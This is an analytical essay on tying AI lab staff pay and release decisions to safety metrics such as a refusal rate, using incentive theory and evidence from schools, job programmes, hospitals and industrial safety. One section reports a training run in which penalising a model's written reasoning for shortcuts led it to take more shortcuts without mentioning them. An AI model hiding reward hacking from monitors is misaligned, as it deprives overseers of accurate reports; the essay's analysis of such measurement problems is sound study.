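Whether it is safe to pay for a measurable task depends on how doing that task affects the unmeasured ones. Holmström and Milgrom give a formula for the case where the employer can measure only one of two tasks. If staff don't mind risk, and each unit of work on known failures makes looking for unknown ones harder by an amount *c*, the best payment per unit of *a* in Larkfield's example is 3 − 4*c*. Dividing by 5 gives the pay weight on the metric.

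| Effect of a unit of work on known failures | Best pay weight | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the search cheaper by 0.25 a unit | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| No effect on the search | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Makes the search dearer by 0.5 a unit | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Makes the search dearer by 0.75 a unit | 0 | 0 |

The right pay weight for the same metric can be 0.8 or zero, depending on how the tasks interact. When that interaction is above 0.75, the formula gives a negative weight, meaning Larkfield would pay staff for a worse reading. Staff could usually produce a worse reading with no effort, so in practice the lowest weight is zero.

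Fixing failures on the list probably leaves less time to look for new ones, at least when the same people do both. An engineer might spend a week on the last few stubborn requests instead of searching. Repairing reported flaws may be different, because an engineer who works out why a jailbreak succeeded learns something about where to look for others. A reward for fast repairs could therefore help the search, but it could also lead engineers to block one phrasing and close the ticket. Larkfield would have to watch how its own staff work to find out which effect is stronger.

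Raising doubts takes little time, since a tester can write a memo about a concern in an afternoon, but the shared bonus discourages it. If a tester adds a new kind of attack to the list and the refusal rate falls by two points, everyone on both teams, including the tester, loses $2,000. With twenty people on the two teams, the total loss is $40,000.

In the model, this is a metric that falls when staff look for unknown failures, such as 5a − 2b. The bonus then directly discourages the search, and staff do less of it than they would for salary alone. The best pay weight drops to 0.24 and the net gain to about 0.8. If Larkfield kept the weight at 0.6, it would be about 1 worse off than with no bonus.

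Holmström and Milgrom give another reason to pay the red team and the training team differently. In their model, it is never best to make two people jointly responsible for the same task, because both then bear the risk of a bad reading when only one needs to. The employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, even if the two are equally able. The person with the easily measured tasks should have a stronger bonus and a somewhat heavier load than the other.

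Larkfield could apply this by paying some engineers for fast repairs and giving the people who look for unknown failures a fixed salary. Holmström and Milgrom warned that this division has limits. They had assumed that an employer can group small tasks however it likes, but a factory worker decides how much to produce and how carefully to produce it while doing the same work. Similarly, an engineer can fix a failure narrowly, so that the model refuses that request, or broadly, so that it refuses everything of that kind. Only the broad fix helps with wording nobody has tried, and the lab can't make one person responsible for the fix and another for how broad it is.

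### How far the assumptions hold

The older theory of risk predicts less incentive pay where results are more uncertain. Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that the data don't support that prediction well. Prendergast had proposed an explanation in a working paper two years earlier. In settled work, a firm knows what its employees should be doing, so it can assign tasks and check that they get done. In uncertain work it doesn't know, so it lets employees choose what to do and pays them for output to keep them from misusing that freedom.

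That argument supports safety bonuses only if the lab has an output measure that captures most of what it wants, as revenue does for a sales team. Managers at an AI lab do have a reason to delegate, because they can hardly tell a red team where the unknown failures are. But the red team's most valuable output may be a disaster that never happens, so Larkfield lacks a measure that would make delegation safe.

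The case against paying heavily on a distorted metric doesn't depend on staff disliking risk. Larkfield's best weight of 0.6 came from a calculation that assumed staff didn't mind risk, and Holmström and Milgrom's argument about the builder holds even if the builder doesn't mind it. Gibbons's *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001) reviews six newer incentive models that all leave out risk aversion, including models of "get what you pay for" problems.

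Employers do seem to consider how risky, distorted and easy to manipulate a metric is. The 2004 version of *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* studied the contracts of car dealership managers, using data on these three properties. Firms appeared to base the most important formula bonus on the best metric available by these criteria. However, a dealership can choose among several reasonable measures of its business, while a lab may have no good measure of unknown failures.

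The squared cosine is much less robust, because it assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that none makes another easier or harder. In *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics*, Schnedler (2006) showed that, among metrics with the same ratio of signal to noise, the perfectly aligned one is sure to be best only under those conditions. Budde gives an example in which the employer values only one of two tasks but the metric rewards both equally. The squared cosine is 0.5, yet the employer can get 75% of the ideal gain, because the two tasks make each other easier and some work on the second was worth having anyway. If the staff dislike risk enough, the employer prefers this metric to a perfectly aligned one with the same ratio of signal to noise. A lab should therefore ask which tasks a bonus would draw people away from, rather than try to calculate the angle for its own metrics.

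The models also assume that pay rises steadily with the metric. Larkfield's bonus rises this way, but the gain on staff shares comes all at once at the release bar, so these calculations understate the pressure on a team just below the bar.

The assumption that fits AI safety worst is that the lab knows how effort turns into safety. In the basic example, Larkfield knew that looking for unknown failures was worth 4 a unit. Suppose the true value is 12. If the two tasks don't affect each other, the best pay weight is still 0.6 and the net gain is still 4.5, but the ideal gain is now 76.5, so Larkfield gets 6% of the ideal gain instead of 36%. It could choose the best pay weight without knowing how much it was missing. If the tasks compete, the mistake also affects the choice of pay weight. With c = 0.5, a lab that believes the value is 4 will choose a weight of 0.2, when the right weight for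 a value of 12 is zero.

As Holmström points out, the employer in the standard model can't see effort but can predict it from the contract. Larkfield would know that a pay weight of 0.6 leads to three units of effort on known failures and none on the search. When the metric came in at 15, the committee would know that the safety value was 9. Staff would have neglected the more valuable task, but nobody would have been misled about the result, and the committee would not need to discount the decision weight beyond correcting the 15 to 9.

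A real committee can't work backwards from the reading in this way. Three units of honest work produce a reading of 15 and a safety value of 9. One unit of honest work and two of gaming also produce a reading of 15, but a safety value of 3.

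## How much does a metric lose once rewards depend on it?

Researchers have measured how much of a rewarded metric's reported improvement was false, and their results range from almost nothing to more than two-thirds. None of the cases they measured involved a refusal rate. The best evidence comes from schools, job-training agencies, company boards and hospitals, where rewards have depended on numbers for decades and researchers could check those numbers against other information.

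The most useful comparison for Larkfield would be with an audit measure, a separate measure of the same thing that nobody's reward depends on. If the refusal rate rises by six points and an audit confirms four of them, the committee should count two-thirds of the gain, a decision weight of about 0.67. Where no audit exists, researchers can ask whether a metric followed the real goal less closely once rewards depended on it.

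### School tests with and without stakes

From 1994 Texas tested pupils in seven grades with its own exam, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and, in some cases, their pay. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with no consequences for pupils or teachers.

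In fourth-grade reading, white pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations on the Texas test between 1994 and 1998 but only 0.13 on the national one, about 42% as much. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, so gains can be compared between tests with different scales.) Pupils of colour gained 0.15 on the national test, about 31% of the largest gain any group made on the Texas test, which was 0.49. If only 31% to 42% of Larkfield's six-point gain were real, the model's true refusal rate would be between 93.8% and 94.5%. Even a decision weight of 0.6 would then be too generous, because it gives an estimate of 95.6%.

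Texas pupils did learn more in some subjects. Fourth graders improved by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the national mathematics test between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain. Their gains on the Texas test from 1994 to 1998 were much larger. A discount makes most sense in cases like this, where scores overstate an improvement that is partly real.

The gap between the two tests reflects more than gaming. Only the Texas test followed the state's curriculum, so pupils may have learned things that the national test didn't cover. Pupils may also try less hard when a test has no consequences, but Klein and colleagues point out that this should be about equally true every year, so it shouldn't affect the gains. A more likely cause is that the Texas test was easy to practise for. Its format and content changed little from year to year, the state published the old questions, and teachers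 gave the test to their own pupils. Larkfield's list of 1,000 requests has much the same weaknesses.

### Cheating in Chicago

Practising for a test is legal and may teach pupils something, whereas changing their answers afterwards is illegal and teaches them nothing. In Chicago, researchers were able to measure how much of a reported gain came from changed answers. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), had the answers that every pupil in grades 3 to 8 gave on the city's standard tests from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils gave the same improbable run of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

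In spring 2002 the school system let them check their method. It retested more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table gives the average gain in reading since the previous spring.

| Type of class | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 44% |
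| Suspicious answers and ordinary gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 47% |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 102% |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 84% |

The average class in the city had gained 14.3 points on the official test, so the most suspicious classes lost all of their extra gain on the retest. Classes with large gains and normal answers kept their whole gain. A school system that, as a precaution, counted only 44% of every reported gain would have credited the good teachers of these classes with 9 points when their pupils had gained 21.

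The discount the school system needed depended on how it used the scores. Suppose 5% of classes cheated and each lost 14 points more than a typical class on a retest. The citywide average gain of 14.3 points would then be too high by 0.7 points, which is hardly worth correcting. But if the city had looked for its best teachers by picking the classes with the largest gains, it would have picked many of the classes that cheated. Larkfield's committee is closer to the second case, because it has a single reading from a team that wants to pass.

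Both parts of that estimate are uncertain. The retest concentrated on the most blatant cases, so the average gain from cheating was probably less than 14 points. But the method also misses a lot of moderate cheating. When Jacob and Levitt simulated a teacher who corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, the method detected it only 4% of the time.

A retest of the same kind also can't detect teaching to the test, because pupils who have practised for one sitting are equally prepared for the next. The 84% in the bottom row is therefore an upper limit on how much of the gain would have appeared on a different kind of test. Some effort in Chicago was misdirected. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) reports that after the city raised the stakes in 1996–97, reading and maths scores rose sharply, but schools also placed more pupils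 in special education and teachers moved away from science and social studies.

The stakes were modest. Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and it stopped promoting low-scoring pupils in certain grades. The promotion rule didn't directly affect teachers' pay, and during this period the city never carried out its threat to close and restaff an elementary school on probation. Even so, in classes one standard deviation below average, the two policies together raised the probability of cheating on a given test by about one percentage point, compared with an average probability of 1.1%. Cheating didn't change significantly in classes one standard deviation above average, where neither policy posed much of a threat.

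### Choosing when to count

Staff can also inflate a metric without recording anything false. The US Job Training Partnership Act funded local agencies to train people for work, and an agency could win extra funding if enough of its trainees had jobs when they left the programme. The agency could choose when a trainee officially left, up to 90 days after the training ended. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies tended to report trainees with jobs promptly and to keep unemployed ones enrolled in case they found work.

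According to Heckman and colleagues, the agencies raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3% by timing their reports, without training anyone better. If every agency had gained the same 11.3 points, the government could have subtracted them and lost no information. But some agencies relied on timing more than others, and those that relied on it most also produced smaller increases in their trainees' earnings. Timing the reports took time and money that the agencies could have spent on training.

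The distortion was also uneven because agencies had to reach a threshold to win an award. Suppose an agency needs a 60% employment rate for the year. On the last day, it has reported 200 trainees and has another 40, all unemployed, whom it can report now or next year.

| Employed among the 200 | Unemployed trainees it reports now | Rate it reports | Rate if it reported everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
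| 150 | All 40 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 130 | 16 | 60.2% | 54.2% |
| 110 | All 40 | 45.8% | 45.8% |

The strongest agency can report everyone and still win. The weakest can't win this year whatever it does, so it reports all its bad results now to improve its chances next year. Only the agency in the middle has a reason to delay reporting unemployed trainees, and its reported rate is six points too high. Courty and Marschke found this pattern in real data, where agencies far above or far below their target reported unemployed trainees sooner. So at Larkfield, a reading of 96.1%, just above the release bar, deserves more suspicion than a reading of 99%, at least if gaming gets harder as the reading rises.

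The government later replaced this metric with employment three months after the end of training. In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008), the same researchers used the change to test whether rewards make a metric less informative. They compared how closely the new metric followed the programme's true goal before and after rewards depended on it. This link should weaken if staff find cheaper ways to raise the number than training people better. An agency could, for example, pay for a trainee's transport to work until the day of the check. The researchers found some evidence that the link had weakened, though later economists who used the same test described the support for this as weak.

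The programme also shows that a bad metric can be hard to recognise by inspection. Officials dropped a metric that rewarded agencies for low costs because they thought it discouraged longer training. Agencies then offered more classroom vocational training, which was the longest and most expensive kind but also the least effective, and trainees' earnings gains fell.

Courty describes the history of these metrics as a loop in which managers learned to game a metric, the government found out and revised it, and managers could then game the new version. On this account, the loss grows with time, so a metric that seems reliable in its first year of bonuses may not seem reliable in its third. Smith reviewed the evidence on the programme and concluded that its performance standards did little to improve trainees' employment and earnings, and encouraged attempts to game the system.

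Rewards can also have no measurable effect. *Performance Pay for Labor Market Program Providers* (Hernaes, 2025) reports a trial in Norway that randomly assigned 4,898 unemployed people. For 37% of them, the private firms running their job programmes earned more if the participants found work. For the rest, the firms received an hourly rate. Employment, earnings and hours worked were about the same in both groups, and the trial was large enough to rule out a difference in employment of more than one percentage point. A bonus on a safety metric may likewise cost a lab money without improving safety or corrupting the metric.

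### A metric chosen for its good record

Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, applied the before-and-after test to executive bonuses. They studied American companies that began paying top executives based on Economic Value Added, roughly a company's profit minus a charge for the capital it uses. They took the companies' real goal to be earning shareholders a better return than other firms did.

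The average correlation between changes in the metric and this return fell from 0.295 in the eight years before a company adopted the metric to 0.070 in the eight years after, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Over the same period, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.012 to 0.104, at companies of similar size in the same industries that didn't adopt the metric. On these figures, paying on the metric removed most of the little information it gave about the return.

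However, companies were more likely to adopt the metric if it had recently tracked their returns well. Some of that good record was luck, so the metric would have tracked returns less closely afterwards even if no one's bonus had depended on it. Sloof and van Praag therefore also compared the adopters with companies where the metric had tracked returns equally well.

| Companies | Correlation before | Correlation after | Change |
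|---|---|---|---|
| Paid executives on the metric | 0.232 | 0.006 | −0.226 |
| Did not, but had a similar record | 0.236 | 0.173 | −0.062 |

The metric still lost more where bonuses depended on it, by 0.164. With ten years on each side instead of eight, the extra loss was 0.093 and could have been due to chance. The before-and-after test is therefore reasonable evidence that rewards damage a metric, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of how much. It also doesn't show that companies chose badly, since Sloof and van Praag note that the alternatives may be distorted even more.

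Larkfield could easily make the same mistake about luck. It trusts its list partly because last year's 92% agreed with a check of real traffic. If it had picked the closest match from five lists, it should expect a worse match this year even if nobody games the metric. A lab that blamed bonuses for the whole decline would discount the metric too heavily.

### Hospital waiting times

The English health service is a good example of gaming and real improvement in the same system. In the early 2000s, under a policy that critics called "targets and terror", the government set maximum waiting times for treatment and published hospital ratings. Managers who missed the targets were more likely to lose their jobs.

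*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects evidence that hospitals and ambulance services gamed their targets. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found that three had deliberately misreported their waiting lists. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. The worst harm came from misdirected effort. One eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

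A related *BMJ* article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, argued that when reported performance meets a target, neither the government nor the public can tell whether all is well or whether the hospital has neglected what the target leaves out, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or falsified the data. Larkfield's committee can't tell which of these explains its 98% either.

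Yet patients did wait less. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health system but didn't adopt the targets. This comparison helps because waiting times might have fallen anyway, for example as health spending rose. They found that the policy reduced the share of people on English waiting lists who had waited a long time, though the size of the reduction differed between published and unpublished data. The British research institute OHE (2016) puts the fall in the share waiting more than six months at about six or seven percentage points, and adds that a follow-up study found no damage to the quality of care, as measured by deaths and readmissions.

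These findings are compatible. Misreporting at three of 41 trusts is serious, but the others could still have made real improvements. Data on deaths and readmissions also wouldn't have revealed the harm at the eye hospital, because they don't count a patient who goes blind while waiting for a follow-up appointment. The follow-up study is therefore good evidence against widespread harm of the kinds it measured, but weak evidence about other kinds.

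The waiting-time target probably remained fairly useful because long waits are a large part of what patients want to avoid. A hospital that shortens its waits helps those patients even if its managers care only about keeping their jobs. A high refusal rate on a fixed list of red-team requests has no such value in itself, because refusing a request that only the red team will ever send makes nobody safer.

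### Injury rates and disasters

Industrial companies were paying people on safety metrics long before AI labs existed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated in a 2012 report that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries or illnesses. Safety experts and industry officials told GAO that such rewards might discourage workers from reporting injuries. If a whole team loses its bonus when one member reports a sprained wrist, that person has both a financial and a social reason not to report it.

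GAO found little research that measured the effect, however, so the evidence here is much weaker than in Chicago or Texas. An injury rate is also hard to audit, because a company can't easily detect an unreported sprain once it has healed, whereas Chicago could retest its pupils.

A metric can also miss a serious risk even when everyone reports honestly. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that BP had relied on the refinery's low rate of personal injuries, which gave a false picture of the risk of a major accident. Staff bonuses also depended partly on that rate. An injury rate doesn't count releases that injure nobody, and the same vent stack had released flammable material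 in eight serious earlier incidents.

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. In its proxy statement the following year, the company described 2010 as "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history", based on its incident statistics. Its executives received about two-thirds of the safety part of their bonuses, and after public criticism they gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. The statistics could have been accurate, because a rate of recordable incidents counts a death as one incident, the same as a cut that needs stitches. A company with 11 deaths can therefore still report a better rate than the year before if it also has 30 fewer minor injuries.

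Neither case proves that bonuses weakened the metric. At Texas City, the injury rate would have been a poor guide to the risk of an explosion even if no one's pay had depended on it. But a bonus can draw more attention to the injury rate and away from hazards such as the vent stack.

Companies track frequent minor incidents because catastrophes are too rare to be a useful measure of safety. Suppose a plant has a 2% chance of a major explosion each year, and poor maintenance doubles it to 4%. The chance of getting through the next year without an explosion falls only from 98% to 96%. Even over ten years, it falls only from 82% to 66%, and no company can wait that long to pay bonuses.

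Minor incidents are common enough to measure every month, but they help measure the risk of a catastrophe only if they share its causes. Gloves and dry floors prevent cuts and falls, whereas preventing an explosion takes working gauges, sound pipes and people willing to stop a restart. The same problem can arise within a single AI safety metric. Suppose ten of Larkfield's 1,000 requests concern weapons that could kill thousands of people. Last month the model answered 20 of the 1,000, including one of those ten. This month it answered 15, including five of the ten. The refusal rate rose from 98% to 98.5%, but the model became far more dangerous.

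### A penalty on a model's reasoning

A similar loss can occur when a lab trains a model, with a score in place of a bonus. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement, and Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes there.

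The comparison with staff has limits. Training makes whatever earned a better score more likely, even if the model has no information about the score. A bonus works only on people who notice it and care about it, and some of them will refuse to game a metric because they think doing so is wrong. Staff can also respond to a promise about how the committee will read a number next December, but that promise doesn't affect training unless the lab changes the score. Google's result is therefore good evidence that pressure on a metric can hide the behaviour the metric was meant to reveal, but it can't show how much a bonus would influence Larkfield's engineers.

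### Large losses and small ones

A metric seems to lose most when the people it rewards also control the record. American training agencies chose when a trainee counted, and Chicago teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were roughly 50% more likely to cheat than those who didn't. Losses also tend to be larger when the metric covers a small, predictable part of the goal, as the Texas test did, and when people are close to a threshold they badly want to reach. Waiting times seem to lose least, because a shorter wait is a real benefit and patients know how long they waited.

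The size of the bonus is a less reliable guide to how much a metric loses. Chicago teachers cheated more after a change that didn't directly affect their pay, while the Norwegian firms' results didn't change even though substantial money was at stake. So a lab can't conclude that its metrics are sound just because it ties little pay to them, especially if staff also own shares whose value depends on a release.

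By these standards, Larkfield's refusal rate is likely to become much less informative. The training team can train the model on the list, the red team that maintains the list shares the bonus, and the rate has to meet a 96% threshold. The time from report to repair should stay more reliable if outside users file the reports, because the lab then doesn't control when the timing starts. A count of serious incidents is hard to falsify when customers and regulators notice them too, though they are too rare for a yearly comparison between models.

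## When does relying less on a metric keep it informative?

Promising to rely less on a metric makes the metric more informative only if staff were gaming it to influence the decision, not just to earn a bonus. Even when the promise works, the benefit is usually modest. In the best-known example, the promise removes about 9% of the committee's error.

### A reading that mixes safety with gaming

Frankel and Kartik's model applies to any decision-maker who wants to know something it can't observe and must rely on a number that other people can raise. In their example, a search engine wants to rank the best websites first, but website owners can tune their pages to look more relevant than they are.

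Larkfield's committee wants to know how much safer the new model really is than last year's. Call this the true gain. The committee doesn't know the true gain, and it also doesn't know how good the training team is at gaming the list, or how willing. It announces its decision weight, and the team then decides how much to game. Each extra bit of gaming costs the team more effort than the last, so the team games in proportion to how much the reading matters:

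measured gain = true gain + decision weight × gaming ability

The committee estimates the true gain by multiplying the measured gain by the decision weight and adding a constant, which corrects for average gaming. As with the job-training agencies, the metric loses information because some teams game more than others and the committee can't tell which.

Suppose there are two possibilities for the new model. In the first, it has a true gain of six points and its team never games the metric. In the second, it has a true gain of two points and its team adds four more by gaming when the decision weight is 1. At that weight, the model would score 98% in either case. If the weight is 0.5, the gaming team adds only two points, so its model scores 96% and the committee can tell the two cases apart. But the committee has promised to count only half of the difference it now sees.

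### From face value to a promise

In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, true gains and gaming ability each have a variance of 1, and neither predicts the other. The committee's error is the average squared difference between its estimate and the true gain. If the committee ignores the metric, its error is 1.

A naive committee uses a weight of 1 because a point on the metric corresponded to a point of safety before anyone had a reason to game the list. The team responds by gaming heavily, and the error is again 1. Even after subtracting the average amount of gaming, the committee does no better than if it had ignored the metric.

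A committee that checks its past estimates will notice the problem. If it used a weight of *w* one year, the best weight in hindsight is 1/(1 + *w*²). A committee that used 1 finds that it should have used 0.5, so it tries 0.5 the next year. The team then games half as much, and the best weight in hindsight is 0.8. The committee tries 0.8 and finds that it should have used 0.61. If it keeps adjusting this way, it eventually settles at about 0.68. This is the self-consistent weight, which economists call a fixed point, because the committee would choose it again after seeing how staff responded to it. At this weight, the error is 0.318.

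The best weight to promise is lower still, at 0.59, and gives an error of 0.289. Commitment therefore removes about 9% of the error that remains once the committee is properly sceptical. The difficulty comes after the team has responded to the promise, when the most accurate estimate would use a weight of 0.74. A committee that broke its word at that point would cut its error to 0.258, but only if the team hadn't expected it to. (Whether staff would believe a committee with that temptation is a separate matter.)

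### Why a small discount helps and a large one doesn't

Part of the committee's error comes from gaming, which leaves the committee uncertain however well it uses the reading. The rest comes from using a weight that isn't the best one in hindsight.

| Decision weight | Error from gaming | Error from using the wrong weight | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.68 (self-consistent) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
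| 0.65 | 0.297 | 0.004 | 0.301 |
| 0.59 (best promise) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.113 | 0.313 |
| 0.40 | 0.138 | 0.248 | 0.386 |
| 0 (ignore the metric) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At a weight of 0.68 the committee is making the best use of the reading, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm, and it immediately reduces gaming. Going from 0.68 to 0.65 cuts the error from gaming by 0.021 and adds only 0.004 for using the wrong weight. As the discount grows, lowering the weight further starts to add more error than it removes. Going from 0.59 to 0.50 cuts the error from gaming by another 0.058 but adds 0.081 for using the wrong weight.

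In this example, promising a weight between about 0.49 and 0.68 is better than using the self-consistent weight, and promising a weight below 0.49 is worse than making no promise. A lab that is already sceptical of its metric therefore benefits from only a limited further discount.

The benefit of committing looks smaller when measured in points. Suppose that without the metric, the committee's guesses about the true gains of Larkfield's models would typically be off by 2 points. Reading the metric sceptically, at the self-consistent weight, reduces that error to about 1.13 points and takes no commitment. The best promise reduces it to about 1.08 points, so almost all of the improvement comes from the sceptical reading.

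The promise also reduces the effort that staff waste on gaming, which these errors don't include. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts that effort by about a quarter. Frankel and Kartik assume a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy, but they point out that one who also cares about wasted effort should choose an even lower weight.

### How much a promise can gain

The 9% could be specific to the numbers chosen, so the table applies the same formula to others. The result depends on how widely teams differ in gaming compared with how widely their true gains differ. This ratio is 1 in the original example, and it rises when the stakes are higher or the metric is easier to manipulate.

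| Gaming relative to true gains | Self-consistent weight | Best promise | Error without a promise | Error with a promise | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.152 | 0.141 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.318 | 0.289 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.500 | 0.461 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.655 | 0.617 | 6% |

The original example is close to the case where a promise helps most. If there is very little gaming, a promise has little to prevent, and if there is a great deal, the metric is poor with or without one. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight to promise is never below about 79% of the self-consistent weight, as long as gaming ability and true quality are unrelated.

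The table also shows that metrics become less informative when staff have more to gain. If the value of a release to the training team doubles, the ratio goes from 1 to 2 and the error rises from 0.318 to 0.500. The best promise lowers the error only to 0.461. A lab whose share price is soaring would need much more than a promise for its metrics to stay as informative as before.

A promise helps more if the teams with the least safe models are also the ones that game most. Frankel and Kartik find this plausible for online sellers, since a seller who buys fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. The same could be true of a training team that runs out of time and trains on the list instead of fixing the model, though nobody has measured this at an AI lab. With a correlation of −0.5 between true gains and gaming ability, and the original example's other numbers, the best promise cuts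 the error from 0.529 to 0.430, a 19% reduction. With a correlation of +0.5, where the best teams are also the best at gaming, the reduction is only 3.5%. In extreme cases with a strong negative correlation, a promise can make an almost worthless metric almost perfect.

### Gaming for the bonus and gaming for the decision

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the decision is the only thing people want to influence. Larkfield's staff have a bonus as well. The illustration below adds one to the model, so that

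gaming = (*b* + *k* × *w*) × gaming ability

where *b* is the pay weight, *w* is the decision weight and *k* is how much staff care about the decision. A promise about the decision weight changes *w* and has no effect on *b*.

| Pay weight *b* | Concern for the decision *k* | Self-consistent weight | Error without a promise | Best promise | Error with a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
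| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.44 | 0.485 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.412 | 0.51 | 0.390 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.59 | 0.289 |

When staff care only about pay, they game the metric by the same amount whatever weight the committee promises to give it. The best weight is then 0.5, the one that is most accurate after the fact. Promising a lower weight only adds error, because the committee discards good information without reducing gaming. A promise of 0.3, for example, would raise the error from 0.50 to 0.58.

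When both motives matter, a promise helps only a little, because the bonus still causes gaming that the promise can't prevent. With a pay weight of 0.5, the best promise is about 0.44, and it reduces the error by 3%, from 0.500 to 0.485.

Lowering the metric's weight in pay does far more than lowering its weight in the decision. If staff care only about pay, halving *b* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.20, provided the committee then raises its decision weight to 0.8 to take advantage of the cleaner reading. If they also care about the decision, abolishing a bonus of 0.5 reduces the error from 0.500 to 0.318 without any promise about the decision. These figures assume that the bonus produces only gaming, so they leave out any honest work the lab would lose by cutting it. But a lab that is mainly worried about the bonus should start by changing the bonus. Promising to give the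 metric less weight in the decision because staff are paid on it may be no more than good statistical practice.

### Release decisions

Staff who own shares have a reason to care whether the committee approves a model. The engineer with $1 million of Larkfield's stock gains $30,000 from a release, and that gain belongs in *k* because it depends on the committee's approval, not on the metric. So a promise may work best at a lab that pays no safety bonus.

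A promise to discount a metric keeps it informative only if the release decision then depends less on that metric. If the refusal list is the only evidence and the bar for release is fixed, giving the list less weight just raises the score the team needs.

The result changes if other evidence can tip the decision. Suppose the committee also considers findings from outside testers, which could move its estimate up or down by as much as 5 points, with every amount in between equally likely. The team doesn't know these findings in advance. Each extra point on the list then raises the chance of release by 10 percentage points if the decision weight is 1, and by 6 if it is 0.6. This is what an extra point is worth to the engineer:

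| | Decision weight 1 | Decision weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected gain on shares | $3,000 | $1,800 |
| Total | $4,000 | $2,800 |

The discount makes this engineer's incentive to game the metric 30% smaller. It doesn't change the incentive of a colleague who has no shares and doesn't mind whether the lab releases the model.

Relying less on a metric also makes no difference to people who want a high score to impress some other audience. Frankel and Kartik contrast a dominant search engine, whose rules website owners watch closely, with one bank among many. A single bank that underuses credit scores will make worse loans than its competitors and hardly affect how borrowers behave. Larkfield is like the search engine when it uses its own private list, but more like the bank when the metric is a public safety benchmark that customers, investors and other employers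 also read.

Frankel and Kartik also analyze a version with a pass/fail test, which shows how awkward such a promise could be in safety work. Suppose 60% of models are safe and always pass, while the team behind an unsafe model can fake a pass. The committee decides what share of customers should get access to each model, and it wants everyone to have access to a safe model and no one to an unsafe one. Faking is worthwhile for a team only if a pass brings more than 40 percentage points of extra access.

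If the committee decides only after seeing the test results, every team passes, and the committee learns nothing and gives each model to 60% of customers. The best promise is to give passing models to 76% of customers and failing models to 36%. The difference is exactly 40 points, so no team gains by faking, and the test separates safe models from unsafe ones perfectly. The average squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.086. A smaller discount would be useless here, because every unsafe team would still fake a pass if the difference were even 41 points.

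But under this promise, the committee has to give 36% of customers a model it knows to be unsafe. This comes out as the best choice because the calculation treats too much access and too little as equally bad. No safety committee should accept that, and one that refuses loses part of the benefit the promise was meant to bring.

### Promotions

When the reward is a promotion, the metric's weight in the decision is also its weight in the reward. Frankel and Kartik give the example of a firm that wants to assign its most important tasks to its most talented employees and judges talent by the results of an earlier project. Employees want those tasks, so they try to make their results look good. If Larkfield promises to give the refusal rate less weight when it chooses next year's team leaders, it lowers the pay weight and the decision weight together, and everyone who hopes to become a leader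 has less reason to game the rate. There is no separate bonus to weaken the effect, so the original figures of 0.68 and 0.59 apply.

The argument depends on gaming being pure waste. Training a model on the exact wording of the list can reasonably be described that way, but a lower weight may also discourage hard work that really makes the model safer.

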